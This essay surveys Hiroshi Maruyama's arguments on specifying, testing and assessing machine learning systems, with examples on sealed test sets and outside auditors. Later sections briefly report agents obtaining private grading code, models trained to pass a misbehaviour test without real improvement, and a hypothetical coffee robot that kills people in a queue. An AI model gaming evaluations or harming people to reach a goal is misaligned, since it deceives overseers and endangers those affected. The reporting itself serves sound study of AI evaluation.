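# Hiroshi Maruyama on the quality and safety of machine learning systems

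## Who is Hiroshi Maruyama, and how does he contrast written and learned software?

Hiroshi Maruyama is a Japanese computer scientist who has argued since 2017 that software learned from data needs its own engineering discipline, which he calls machine learning engineering (*kikai gakushū kōgaku*). Programmers have traditionally decided what a program must do and then written the instructions that do it. With machine learning, developers instead collect examples of inputs and desired outputs, and an algorithm fits a mathematical function to them. Engineers have spent half a century working out how to plan, test and maintain written software, but Maruyama thinks much of that knowledge does not apply to learned software.

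He came to this view after working in three fields. From 1983 to 2009 he worked on machine translation, handwriting recognition, web services and security at IBM, mostly at its Tokyo research laboratory, which he directed from 2006. According to his University of Tokyo laboratory profile, *Hiroshi Maruyama*, he then spent a year at Canon and five at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, where he turned to statistical modelling. In 2016 he joined Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company then two years old, and took up deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. He has been a director there and chair of the audit and supervisory committee since September 2025, according to the company's *Leadership* page, and its factsheet (Preferred Networks, 2025) confirms the board post. He was also a senior researcher at the University of Tokyo when he gave an undated talk,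 *人工知能研究の今までとこれから* ("AI research until now and from now on"), in 2025 or later.

### The thermometer example

Maruyama's standard illustration is a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The requirement for the written version is to take a temperature in Celsius and return the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The programmer already knows that F = 1.8C + 32 and turns that knowledge into code. In the slides of Maruyama's *Impact of Deep Learning on our Society* (2018), the function body is a single line. This is deductive development, in which the program follows from stated requirements and prior knowledge that the programmer refines step by step.

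If nobody knows the formula, the developer can use inductive development instead, which Maruyama describes in the journal article *アジャイルな社会に向けて* (2018) ("Towards Agile Society"). The developer buys one thermometer of each kind, reads both from time to time, and writes down the pairs of readings as training data. Real thermometers err a little, so the pairs scatter around the true line. The developer then picks a model, meaning a family of candidate functions, such as all straight lines F = aC + b. The numbers a and b are the model's parameters, and training means finding good values for them. A loss function defines what counts as good. The usual choice here is the mean squared error, which is the average, over all the pairs, of the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings.

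An invented example shows what this procedure produces. Suppose the Fahrenheit thermometer reads 33, 49, 69 and 85 at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, so that every reading is off by one degree. The line with the smallest mean squared error is F = 1.76C + 32.6, with a loss of 0.8. The true formula has a loss of 1.0 on the same readings. Loss is the algorithm's only measure, so it selects the learned line over the true formula, even though the line has a lower loss only because it fits the thermometer's errors. The difference hardly matters within the range of the readings, but at the boiling point of water the learned line gives 208.6 degrees instead of 212.

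A straight line was a lucky choice of model, of course, since the true relation is one. Maruyama's slides make a point of this "catch": the developer must fix the model in advance, and choosing it is hard. Too rigid a family misses the pattern, while a family with too many parameters can follow every accident of the data and do badly on new inputs, which is called overfitting. He presents deep learning as a way around most of the difficulty. His demonstration network takes one number in and gives one number out, with two hidden layers of ten nodes each between them. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and, in the hidden layers, passes the result through a ramp function that turns negative values into zero. The parameters add up as follows:

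- input to first hidden layer: 10 weights and 10 biases, making 20
- first to second hidden layer: 10 × 10 weights and 10 biases, making 110
- second hidden layer to output: 10 weights and 1 bias, making 11

The network therefore uses 141 parameters for a task that needs only two. Training starts from some initial values, measures the error on the data, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Maruyama says that, empirically, such flexible networks in many cases don't overfit much, although one would expect them to overfit badly.

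Maruyama also makes the stronger claim that deep learning is a universal way of computing, or "pseudo Turing complete", based on a 1989 theorem by the mathematician George Cybenko. Cybenko proved that a big enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or how much data that would take. It therefore supports little more than the claim that learned programs can in principle cover a very wide range of tasks.

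The temperature example is a little misleading because the written formula is so clearly better than a learned model with 141 parameters. Learning is useful for tasks where no one can write the formula. As Maruyama points out in the later talk, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. No programmer can state which combinations of those numbers show a cat. He treats a network with tens of millions of parameters, trained on such pictures, as the same kind of fit as the thermometer example, but with more dimensions. He treats large language models the same way, as estimates of the probability of the next word given the words before it.

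At a workshop in December 2017, Maruyama advised writing the program when the model is well understood and learning it when the model is too complex to write down. He added that real systems will always combine the two. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) wrote up the workshop in *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("The paradigm shift to machine-learning-based system development"). Toshikazu Fukushima of JST gave the same audience an example of a combined system, an alarm that notifies an administrator when a machine behaves abnormally. A programmer can write the condition by hand (sensor above 90 degrees) or have an algorithm learn the boundary from normal and abnormal samples, but in either case ordinary code sends the message.

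### Where the requirements go

In the 2018 slides, Maruyama sorts development into three styles according to how the requirements are specified. In deductive development, engineers first write down the requirements, then build a model and refine it into a system of separate modules, which for a self-driving car might be recognition, planning and feedback control. In inductive development, the training data are the requirements, and the result is a single undivided network from input to output. In trial-and-error development, better known as reinforcement learning, the system acts with some randomness and then receives a score, so the requirements take the form of feedback. Preferred Networks used this method for a demonstration of cars that learn to avoid collisions, shown at the 2016 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas.

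For Maruyama, where the requirements sit matters because it affects how hard they are to change. Software developers borrowed their early methods from manufacturing, where going back to an earlier stage is very expensive, so they tried to settle every requirement before building anything. Agile development, which works in short cycles and revisits the requirements in each, made going back easier. He sees inductive development as the next step, because developers can change what the program does by changing the examples and training it again.

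The slides put the cost of such a modification at "virtually zero". In his article, Maruyama says this is true only if developers can get the new training data cheaply and one ignores the cost of computation. Even this seems too generous, because it omits the cost of checking the result. Fukushima observed at the JST workshop that further training may shift the behaviour of the whole model, whereas a repair to a written program can stay within one module. If so, a developer who retrains a network to fix one fault has to recheck everything that used to work.

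In a 2021 talk, *ものづくりとソフトウェア* ("Manufacturing and software"), Maruyama put the contrast more generally, distinguishing programs that people make from programs that people search for. In a family of functions f with adjustable parameters θ (theta), each setting of θ is one program, and programming means finding one of the settings that satisfy the specification. For the straight line, θ is the pair a and b, and the method of least squares finds the best pair directly. For a neural network, θ is all the weights and biases, and training searches for it in small steps. The family can even be the set of all C programs, which lets him include automatic program repair, where a tool searches for an edit that makes a faulty program pass its tests.

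What changes along the way is the specification. For a written program it is a proposition S, which the program either satisfies or doesn't. For a learned program Maruyama replaces S with an error measure L(T, θ), the loss of the program θ on a set of examples T. With squared error this would be

$$L(T,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

where T contains n inputs x, each with its desired output y. He builds the bridge between the two with test-driven development, a practice in which programmers write the tests first and then just enough code to pass them. A test suite, on his reading, already approximates a specification by a finite list of examples, so ordinary programmers have been moving in this direction for years without any neural networks. He also cites "Software 2.0", a 2017 essay in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described deep learning as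 a new way of writing software.

This version improves on the one from 2018 because it treats written and learned software as differing in two specific respects, rather than as opposites. The differences are the family of programs the developer searches and what counts as success. This version also reveals a gap. A program either satisfies a proposition or does not, but with an error measure someone has to decide how low is low enough. Someone also has to choose T, and the slides are inconsistent about it. They define T as the training data, then describe L(T, θ) as the error on test data. The difference matters because, as the four thermometer readings show, a program can have a lower error than the true relationship on the data it learned from.

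### The software crisis and the agenda of 2017–18

Maruyama used history to argue for a new discipline. Companies in 2017 complained that they could not find enough AI specialists, and the usual remedy was to train more of them. At the JST workshop he recalled that when IBM brought out its powerful System/360 mainframes in the 1960s, the industry found that hardly anyone could program them, since programming then meant assembly language. People spoke of a software crisis. He said this crisis led to software engineering, which in turn led to Fortran and object-oriented programming. Fortran actually came before the System/360 (IBM released it in 1957, seven years before it announced the mainframes), but the lesson doesn't depend on the order. The industry got out of its shortage largely by changing how people wrote programs. When a questioner asked whether he wanted more trained people, he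 said that he did, but that there had to be a methodology to teach them, and not just instruction in how to use Chainer, his company's deep learning toolkit.

*機械学習工学* (2019) ("Machine learning engineering"), a special feature in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, also compared the difficulties of machine learning with the late, over-budget and unreliable software of half a century earlier, and expected engineers to overcome the new problems as they had the old. Shin Nakajima, a software engineering researcher at the National Institute of Informatics, told the JST workshop that he had asked several specialists how they debugged deep learning programs, and was surprised to learn that they did nothing he would recognise as checking a program for correctness. Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018), a group that included Maruyama, wrote that conventional software engineering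 had hardly worked at all for machine learning.

The analogy is weaker as a forecast of how the new discipline will develop. Engineers in the 1960s could hope to write down what a payroll program should do. Maruyama holds that nobody can do this for many learned programs, so the new discipline has to work without the specifications that software engineering started from.

In his own work, the term dates from August 2017, when he and Kido presented a paper on machine learning engineering and the reuse of "AI work products" at a workshop in Melbourne. The workshop ran from 19 to 21 August, according to its call for papers, *SRAI_2017* (2017). A Japanese paper, *Kikai gakushū kōgaku ni mukete* ("Towards machine learning engineering"), followed in September, and he used the same title for his JST talk in December.

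Reuse came first on the agenda he set out there, because he regards the history of software engineering as a history of reuse. Trained models allow kinds of reuse that ordinary programs don't. A developer can copy a model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from a slightly different field. Developers can also average the outputs of several models for the same task, which tends to give better results than the individual models do. In distillation, a developer sends many inputs to someone else's model, records its answers, and uses them to train a new model. The new model performs much like the old one but is entirely different internally, and Maruyama noted that there was no consensus on whether this counts as copying.

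His other themes in December were quality assurance and requirements. The February 2018 slides add tools and operation, mostly as open questions. How does one translate a requirement into a training set, and explain the strengths and weaknesses of machine learning to a client? What would a regression test (a check that a change has not broken existing behavior) look like for a model? How should a team keep track of its data sets and trained models, and how can it detect during operation that real-world conditions no longer match the training data? Some of these problems are mundane. For example, Maruyama warned at JST that a model depends on exactly how its developers cleaned the training data, and that it loses accuracy if the live system cannot clean incoming data in the same way.

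Much of the list reappears in the abstract of Maruyama's 2022 keynote, *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, where the headings are requirements, testing and quality assurance, tools and computing infrastructure, and operation and management. Reuse, his opening theme in 2017, is no longer included.

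## Why does he say learned software cannot be fully specified or proved correct?

Maruyama gives two largely independent reasons. The first is that a program fitted to a sample can be wrong about anything the sample left out. The second is that a system built to maximise a score needs that score expressed in numbers, and he doubts that anyone can include everything people care about in it.

### Learning from a sample

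At the JST workshop in December 2017, he described three limits that he considers inherent in statistical machine learning, including deep learning. The first is that learning uses the past to predict the future, so it works only while both follow the same probability distribution. He mentioned that Masashi Sugiyama of the research institute RIKEN was looking for ways to loosen this condition a little. In the discussion, Sato of the analytics company BrainPad said that a supplier can promise a forecasting model's accuracy for a month or perhaps a year, but that the accuracy declines as the world changes.

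Even when the distribution doesn't change, Maruyama considers a model almost powerless outside the region its training data cover, though it interpolates very well between known points. The thermometer line that missed the boiling point of water by more than three degrees is a mild example. Clients sometimes ask him for a deep learning system that will handle emergencies, and he tells them it can't be done because the data lack examples of emergencies.

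This account overstates how reliable interpolation is, since networks can evidently also fail on inputs very close to their training data. Fukushima had opened the same workshop with a report that a little noise on a stop sign could make a network read it as a speed limit. The altered sign looks almost identical to an ordinary one to a person, so it is hardly an unfamiliar input.

The limit Maruyama thinks most important is that training data are a random sample. If someone rolls a die 100 times, it will almost certainly not come up one every time, but nobody can rule it out. For a fair die the probability is

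$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{100}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-78}$$

which is absurdly small and still not zero. Any training set may be skewed in some such way, so nobody can promise that the resulting model is right. Maruyama's English slides of February 2018 put the conclusion as 'No guarantee of "100% correctness"'.

An engineer can safely ignore odds as small as those in the dice example, so rare events on the road illustrate the problem better. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a child runs out from behind a bus on one trip in 10,000, and a developer records 10,000 independent trips. The chance that none of the recordings contains such a child is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 per cent. A model trained on those recordings would have no example of the case that matters most.

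Nakajima, the software engineering researcher, made a stronger version of the argument at the workshop. Ordinary developers also work with uncertainty, he said, but mostly because they stop refining their picture of the problem when it gets too expensive. They could remove that uncertainty with more effort, but machine learning developers can't, because they observe only the sample and never the distribution behind it. The dice example leaves out this difficulty. We can calculate the odds of 100 ones because we already know the die is fair, and the 37 per cent likewise depends on a rate that I made up.

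Nakajima compares learned models with ordinary code, where a programmer can state a precondition, such as that an input must lie between 1 and 10, and have the running program reject anything else. If training data followed a simple distribution, developers could similarly calculate how unusual each new input was. Real data sets don't, so developers can't state in the same way which inputs the model can safely receive.

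Maeda, who ran a JST research programme, doubted that any of this was new. Machines that read postcodes have always made mistakes, and customers accept the machines if they reach, say, 99.9 per cent accuracy on an agreed benchmark. Maruyama conceded that the problem was old and said that what counts is whether the customer accepts it. I think Maeda was right about error rates. But Fukushima, who had once worked on postal readers, pointed out that a sorting office sees its errors in the daily mail. Someone who installs a recognition system under different lighting has no such record to go on.

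### What can still be measured, and what can be proved

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) of the carmakers' supplier DENSO examined how much of conventional quality assurance still applies to machine learning. They used SQuARE, an international standard that defines software quality through ratios of countable elements. For each of 366 elements, they asked whether any of four features of machine learning would make it unmeasurable: missing requirements specifications, missing design specifications, weak robustness and lack of transparency. They judged 20 of the 1,464 combinations to be a problem, eight because of missing requirements and seven because of weak robustness.

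Twenty is a small number, but the count treats every element as equally important, and the losses include the measure of whether the software is correct. SQuARE defines functional correctness as

$$X = 1-\frac{A}{B}$$

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, B has no clear value, because pedestrians come in endless varieties (old, young, carrying umbrellas) and each could count as a separate function. A is no better, since a slight change in the picture can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

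Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers specify the conditions in which a system will operate and the performance it needs in each. In their example, 40 per cent of the test data come from fine days and 10 per cent from rainy nights. The model must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians on fine days, when there are many of them, and 85 per cent on rainy nights. A client can agree to these requirements before training begins, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

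They also review methods for proving properties of networks, which complicates Maruyama's claim. Reluplex, for example, is a solver that either proves a stated property of a network or finds an input that violates it, provided the network uses the ramp function. Random sampling doesn't prevent such a proof, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. One could try to prove that Maruyama's 141-parameter network stays within half a degree of 1.8C + 32 for every input from 0 to 100, because the formula gives the property to prove. No one has a formula for "pedestrian", so no one can state the corresponding property for the brake, and without that specification its correctness can't be proved.

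### The car that never moves

Maruyama bases his argument about requirements on his company's cars, which learn to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning. The developer has to choose a penalty for crashing. An infinite penalty would put safety first, but it produces a car that never moves. Human developers take it for granted that a car should go somewhere, but here they have to state that goal and assign it a value.

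To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a completed trip is worth 10, parking is worth 0, and each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash with penalty P. The expected value of driving is then 10 − P/10,000.

| Crash penalty | Expected value of driving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | drive |
| 100,000 | 0 | either |
| 200,000 | −10 | park |
| infinite | minus infinity | park |

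With a crash penalty above 100,000, parking is optimal. If engineers halve the risk of a crash, that threshold doubles to 200,000, but a car with an infinite penalty should stay parked unless the risk is zero. Any finite penalty sets an acceptable level of risk; at 50,000, for example, the car should drive whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 5,000. In his essay *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), written around the turn of 2020, Maruyama argues that people live with the illusion that a car can be safe and also move, and that optimisation forces them to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

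He therefore rejected an expert's view, collected by Fukushima before the workshop, that machine learning systems don't allow strict requirements. He accepted that generative models are very hard to evaluate. But reinforcement learning can't start without an exactly defined utility function, so in his view optimisation needs stricter requirements than ordinary software. Programmers have always filled gaps in a specification with common sense, which he considers a bad habit, but an optimiser can't do this.

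Maruyama told the JST audience a story that had come up at the Melbourne conference in August. Someone asks a robot to fetch coffee. It goes to the Starbucks downstairs, finds a long queue, shoots everyone in it and returns with the coffee. Asked why it killed people, the robot answers that nobody had told it not to. Maruyama thinks that writing out the whole utility function for such a robot amounts to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state which of the countless facts about the world an action affects and which it doesn't. One can define the goal well enough in a closed world such as Go, but he thought this was probably impossible in an open world, or at least a problem with no known solution.

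The robot example supports a stronger conclusion than the car example, because the robot's designers would have to list everything they don't want without knowing when the list is complete, while the car's designers know what they have left out and need to choose a number. Sato responded that many commercial uses are more like Go, and that a shop recommending products customers often buy together, for example, can define its requirements perfectly well. Requirements can also be hard to specify in ordinary software projects. In the 2021 talk on manufacturing and software, Maruyama's first uncertainty about such projects is whether the written requirements express what the customer really expects.

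### Contain or embrace

Maruyama raises the same doubt on a larger scale in his slides for *超知能のある社会* ("A society with superintelligence"), a talk he gave at an engineering symposium on 4 March 2025. He asks what people should do about machines that surpass them in every intellectual respect, and gives two possible answers. One is to "contain" the machines by constraining them so that they don't threaten people, as in the EU's AI regulation and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The other is to "embrace" the machines by merging with them and aiming at a higher form of civilisation, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil hopes.

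Maruyama objects to containment because it may be impossible to define a policy without gaps, and some people may not follow the policy anyway. He adds that an extraterrestrial civilisation might regard human-centredness as a threat, which is harder to assess. The objection about gaps is the same problem as the coffee robot, with prohibitions in place of a utility function. It is a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but it doesn't show that containment fails, since criminal law also has gaps and still prevents a good deal of crime. Embracing the machines doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because someone would still have to say what the merged civilisation should value. Maruyama lists serious drawbacks to this option too: individual identity may blur, people may lose much of what makes them human, and basic human rights may need revision. He doesn't choose between the two options in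 the slides.

One of Maruyama's slides includes the question of why the people who worry about AGI risks such as loss of control are so disproportionately white men, and the answer that this is an "agenda of the strong". He credits this to the page of a user called "rmaruy" on researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers. The names are similar, but Maruyama signs his slides "@maruyama", so the claim is someone else's. Maruyama himself asks how superintelligence looks to those who are not strong.

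### Explanations for whom?

Maruyama responded at the JST workshop to the complaint that deep learning can't explain its results. He said a complete explanation is always available, because a neural network is a program on a digital computer. In principle, anyone can reproduce the computation bit by bit if they keep the same things the later essay lists: the input, the training data, the settings chosen before training and the random starting values. But millions of parameters each shift the output slightly, and no human can comprehend all of those effects together.

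People who ask for an explanation want one that satisfies them, and he says nobody has properly defined what that means. An expert may follow an account that a layperson can't, so the problem is partly about the limits of human understanding. This seems right, though it uses the word "explanation" for different things. A full trace of a computation records what happened, but an engineer usually wants to know what would have happened if the input had been different, for example if the pedestrian had worn a different coat.

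In 2017 Maruyama also suggested that if someone could measure how convincing an explanation is, one could train a network to maximise it. His own argument about utility functions counts against this idea, because a system rewarded for convincing people will produce whatever convinces them, whether or not it is true. In the same essay, he warns that machine learning can exploit people's cognitive biases to steer their decisions.

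He met more resistance in 2019, when he lectured to the 人工知能学会 (the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, JSAI) on what he called high-dimensional science, whose models have too many variables for people to grasp. One listener asked whether having a model that works only as an undivided whole amounts to not understanding what it models. Maruyama answered that human understanding isn't always necessary if prediction and control are accurate enough. Another listener said that knowledge beyond human cognition sounded more like faith than science. Maruyama replied that a proposition counts as scientific at least if evidence could refute it. That answers the charge of faith, but a model can pass every such test for years and then fail when conditions change, and understanding why it works is one of the few ways to anticipate that failure.

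Takafumi Koshinaka raised the most practical objection. He called the missing specifications a serious problem because customers always demand quality assurance, and that is why they pay. Maruyama replied that many IT projects can't write their requirements down in advance, and that agile development exists for this reason. This answers part of the objection, since short development cycles help clients discover what they want, but they don't assure anyone that the product will work as it should. He was more helpful when someone asked how to persuade customers who refuse to use systems they can't see inside. He said developers should explain what they intended when they chose the training data and the reward function. In response to one criticism, he also admitted that he might have overpromised in saying that deep learning needs no model.

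### What has changed since 2017

Some of his statements about what learning systems can do are now out of date. In December 2017 he said that deep learning could not have flashes of insight or adapt to circumstances, and he agreed with a questioner that it probably wouldn't achieve human-like intelligence by itself. Around the start of 2020 he still described robots that think for themselves about new situations as science fiction, though he said he meant only the present.

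"Almost powerless" is no longer a fair description of learned systems on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026 the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely without help. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Because it was the first such proof, Claude can't have copied it from its training data.

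The case for certainty has changed much less. Nobody had to trust Claude, because Lean checked the result. In 2017 Maruyama praised programs that divide the work in this way, with a neural network suggesting where to look and an exact search doing the rest, and he named theorem proving as an example. The same method works for software. Someone states a property that a program should have, and Lean checks a proof that the code has it. The proof guarantees that the code has this property, but it doesn't show how the model that found the proof will behave.

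Specifications are also getting easier to produce, at least for small programs. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark of verifiable programs. They are "arguably" valid because a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what was wanted.

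Developers have partly replaced the utility function with written descriptions of how models should behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training models to understand such a specification so that later training carries over better to new situations. The large share of human writing used to train a model includes people's objections to being shot, so ignorance is no longer the likely cause of disaster, as it was for the coffee robot. The model may still fail to act on that information. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits didn't. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Safety training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar situations,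 but the failure of the direct method suggests that Maruyama's warning about regions the data don't cover also applies to safety training.

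## How would he measure quality, and who would answer for failures?

Since nobody can guarantee a learned program in advance, Maruyama proposes measuring its quality once it is finished. He argued for this at the JST workshop in December 2017, starting with the software that people already trust.

### Reviews in place of measurements

Maruyama told JST that when a deep learning system causes an accident, people will say they knew it would. He wanted to ask them whether conventional development is any safer. Makers of embedded software often follow the V-model, in which engineers move from requirements through design to code, then run tests that match each stage, but their programs still contain bugs. Maruyama cited industry statistics of about 0.4 defects per 1,000 lines found after release, and said the figure for safety-critical systems was similar. At that rate, a 100,000-line program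 would have about 40 defects found after release. He concluded that conventionally written software is not so different from deep learning.

That conclusion goes too far, because defect density counts mistakes in a program's code, not failures in use. The program fails at most once in 25,000 runs if each of the 40 defects causes trouble once in a million runs, but it fails one time in ten if one of them lies on a path that every tenth run takes. A model that is 99 per cent accurate fails on one input in 100, and nobody can say how many "defects" it has. The statistics do show that customers accept imperfect software, and he needs only that for the next step of his argument.

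That step concerns how makers vouch for imperfect software. He said they mostly offer process quality, meaning that the program should be good because they built it in a certain way. A typical indicator is how much reviewing the team did during development, which he called a very indirect measure.

Nakajima's talk at the same workshop helps explain the habit. Safety standards assume that hardware can break at random but that software fails only through design mistakes, so software makers concentrate on preventing them. Nakajima tentatively suggested that learned systems have both kinds of fault. A bug in the training program is a design mistake, while an unlucky sample of training data is closer to a random breakdown. If so, it makes sense to measure a failure rate for learned software, as engineers do for hardware.

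### The sealed test set

Developers have to watch two kinds of error. Training error is a model's error on the examples it learned from, and generalisation error is its error on new examples. An overfitted model has a low training error and a high generalisation error. The thermometer line is a small example. Its loss on the four readings it was fitted to was 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the true formula. On new readings at the same temperatures, again off by a degree at random, the line's loss would average 1.2, while the formula's would still be 1.0.

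To estimate generalisation error, developers hold back some data, usually called the validation set. They train the model, check its score on these data, adjust the settings and train again. Maruyama pointed out that after many such rounds the held-back data have also influenced the model, so it fits them better than it will fit new data.

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on 1,000 held-back examples, and every version is really 90 per cent accurate. Each score will typically be off by about one percentage point by chance. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best score will be about 92.4 per cent, but the developer who keeps that version will still have a model that is 90 per cent accurate.

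Maruyama's remedy is to set aside another batch of data before training starts and never let the people doing the training see it. He said that even deep learning researchers are sometimes careless about this. He also wanted developers to call the tuning data the verification set and keep the word "validation" for the data set aside. This would follow software engineering, where verification usually means checking a program against its specification and validation means checking that it does what its users need.

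The new name slightly overstates what the test can show, because data set aside from a collection have the same gaps as the rest of it. If the developer never filmed in snow, the sealed test won't include snow either, so an assessor who wants to know whether a product suits its users has to gather data independently.

Maruyama wanted a third party to hold the sealed data and run the test, which would measure product quality directly. His model was the Japan New Car Assessment Program, which tests how well cars protect people in crashes. He thought software had an advantage because an assessor can crash only a few cars of each type but can test all of the software. The test does cover every copy, since copies are identical and testing doesn't destroy them, but it covers only a sample of the possible inputs. The method also isn't specific to learned software, since an assessor could run a payroll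 program on secret cases too.

Such a test is hard to keep up to date because "changing anything changes everything", a principle Maruyama took from a paper by Google engineers. Every piece of software and data in the pipeline affects the final accuracy, and nobody can test the pieces one at a time. A test result therefore covers only the exact version tested. If the developer retrains the model on one more month of data, the assessor has to test it again.

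But every repeat makes the test less secret. Fuyuki Ishikawa and Susumu Tokumoto explained in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* (2019) ("Testing and verification of machine learning applications") that developers who can run a test many times can tune the model to pass it. Some engineers might therefore use the data for a release decision only once. An assessor would need a steady supply of new data, which Maruyama's proposal doesn't provide for.

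### What a clean result proves

Maruyama didn't say how large a sealed test should be. The following calculation is standard statistics and not his. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of 3,000-case tests.

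| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

If the system fails once during the test, the assessor needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1 per cent limit on the failure rate. The assessor also has to count how many attempts a company makes. A model that fails in exactly 0.1 per cent of cases has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. If a company submits 20 such models, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

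A few thousand test cases are easy to find for a postcode reader, but a test of that size is a poor measure of how a car handles rare accidents. In the last section's invented example, a child runs out from behind a bus on one trip in 10,000. A sealed test of 3,000 ordinary trips would have a 74 per cent chance of including no such child, so a car that hits the child every time would probably pass.

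Crash tests avoid this difficulty because the assessor stages the accident. An assessor could likewise stage 3,000 varied scenes in which a child runs into the road. If the car avoids every child, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 0.1 per cent. Since the situation arises on one trip in 10,000, the car would then hit a child on fewer than one trip in 10 million. Showing this through ordinary driving would take about 30 million trips.

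The car-safety comparison therefore supports staged tests more strongly than sealed ones. But an assessor can stage only the dangers that somebody has thought of. In *機械学習を用いたシステムの品質管理におけるベストプラクティスについて*, a 2024 paper on best practices, Maruyama called for ways to list the hazards of each field.

### Can one kind of test serve every field?

In response to Akira Maeda's objection about postcode readers, Maruyama also conceded that suppliers could keep the old model of quality if customers would accept it. Fukushima saw that customers might not, because those who notice particular mistakes ask the supplier to fix each one, and a learned model is hard to repair one mistake at a time.

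If suppliers were already measuring accuracy, as Maeda objects, Maruyama's proposal adds only the secrecy and the outside assessor.

Nakajima thought a benchmark for self-driving cars would be worth its cost, given what is at stake, but he questioned whether anyone could build one for every field that uses machine learning. Sato of BrainPad described online product recommendations as a case where nobody can define the right answer, since a shop's sales also depend on its current promotions. He said his company could vouch only for the logic by which the system chooses products, which is process quality.

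Nakajima preferred graded levels of assurance. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels, and the car industry's functional safety standard has four. He wanted similar levels for machine learning, based on how often a failure would happen and how much harm it would do, with independent bodies checking each product against its level. In an interview for NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), he suggested starting with uses where failure matters little. Where lives are at stake, he would let learned systems only support human decisions.

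This fits Maruyama's proposal because the level could determine how long a test has to be. A shop might need 300 clean cases, while an emergency brake might need millions. Maruyama named Nakajima's idea, in which Japan would set a world standard for assessing quality, as the strongest candidate for a national research project.

However, an outside assessor isn't enough by itself. Nakajima had heard that security certification bodies vary greatly in skill, and that the weaker ones do little more than check documents. Customers who used a weaker one would be paying a third party for evidence of process quality.

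Process records do help explain failures in a way that test scores can't. Hironobu Fujiyoshi of Chubu University wanted to be able to trace a model back to its training data, as a shopper can trace a vegetable to the field where it grew. If a test shows that a model fails in the rain, the records may show that nobody trained it on data from rainy days.

### Tests and auditors in 2026

Maruyama worried mainly that test data would leak to the developers. In 2026 experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on cases similar to those in one test raised the score on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits. The experiments suggest that keeping the test items secret isn't enough, because a developer who knows what kind of question to expect can raise a score without seeing the questions. An assessor needs several different tests, including some of a kind the developer hasn't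 anticipated.

A sealed test now has to be kept from the system being tested as well as from its makers, because the system may search for the answers, which the image classifiers of 2017 could not do. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents obtained private grading code, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

Outside assessment is at least becoming more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six US companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. This is weaker than what Maruyama proposed, because the companies hire the auditors themselves. The minimum standards due in January 2027 cover internal controls, which again concern process.

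### What researchers answer for

Maruyama's fullest statement on responsibility is his essay for CNET Japan on what AI researchers should do. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it in the last days of 2019 or very early in 2020. It opens with the Christmas issue of the *Economist*, which its reference list dates to 18 December 2019, and mentions a recent statement on fairness, which the list dates to 10 December.

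Maruyama thinks researchers have to help the public properly discuss the harm technology does, starting with the word "AI". He rejects the excuse that every technology has a good side and a bad side and is not itself to blame. Researchers use "AI" as the name of a field, companies put it on air conditioners and microwave ovens to make them sound better, and other people use it for an imagined machine with general intelligence. Maruyama asks whose fault it is when a researcher says "AI" to mean machine learning and a customer hears "general intelligence", and he clearly thinks it is the researcher's.

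He tells researchers to say "machine learning" or "optimisation" instead of "AI". Some reply that customers don't understand those words, and he asks whether customers understand "AI" any better. He also warns colleagues not to use the AI boom to sell products or win grants. In 2019 he admitted that he may have fallen short of this demanding standard when he said that deep learning needs no model.

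Maruyama wants researchers to direct public fear at real dangers. He thinks the trolley problem, in which a machine must choose whom to run over, is a distraction for self-driving cars because good engineers prevent the situation from arising. He worries much more about systems that predict people's reactions and steer their choices. He sees these systems as a threat to democracy and wants researchers to keep warning about them.

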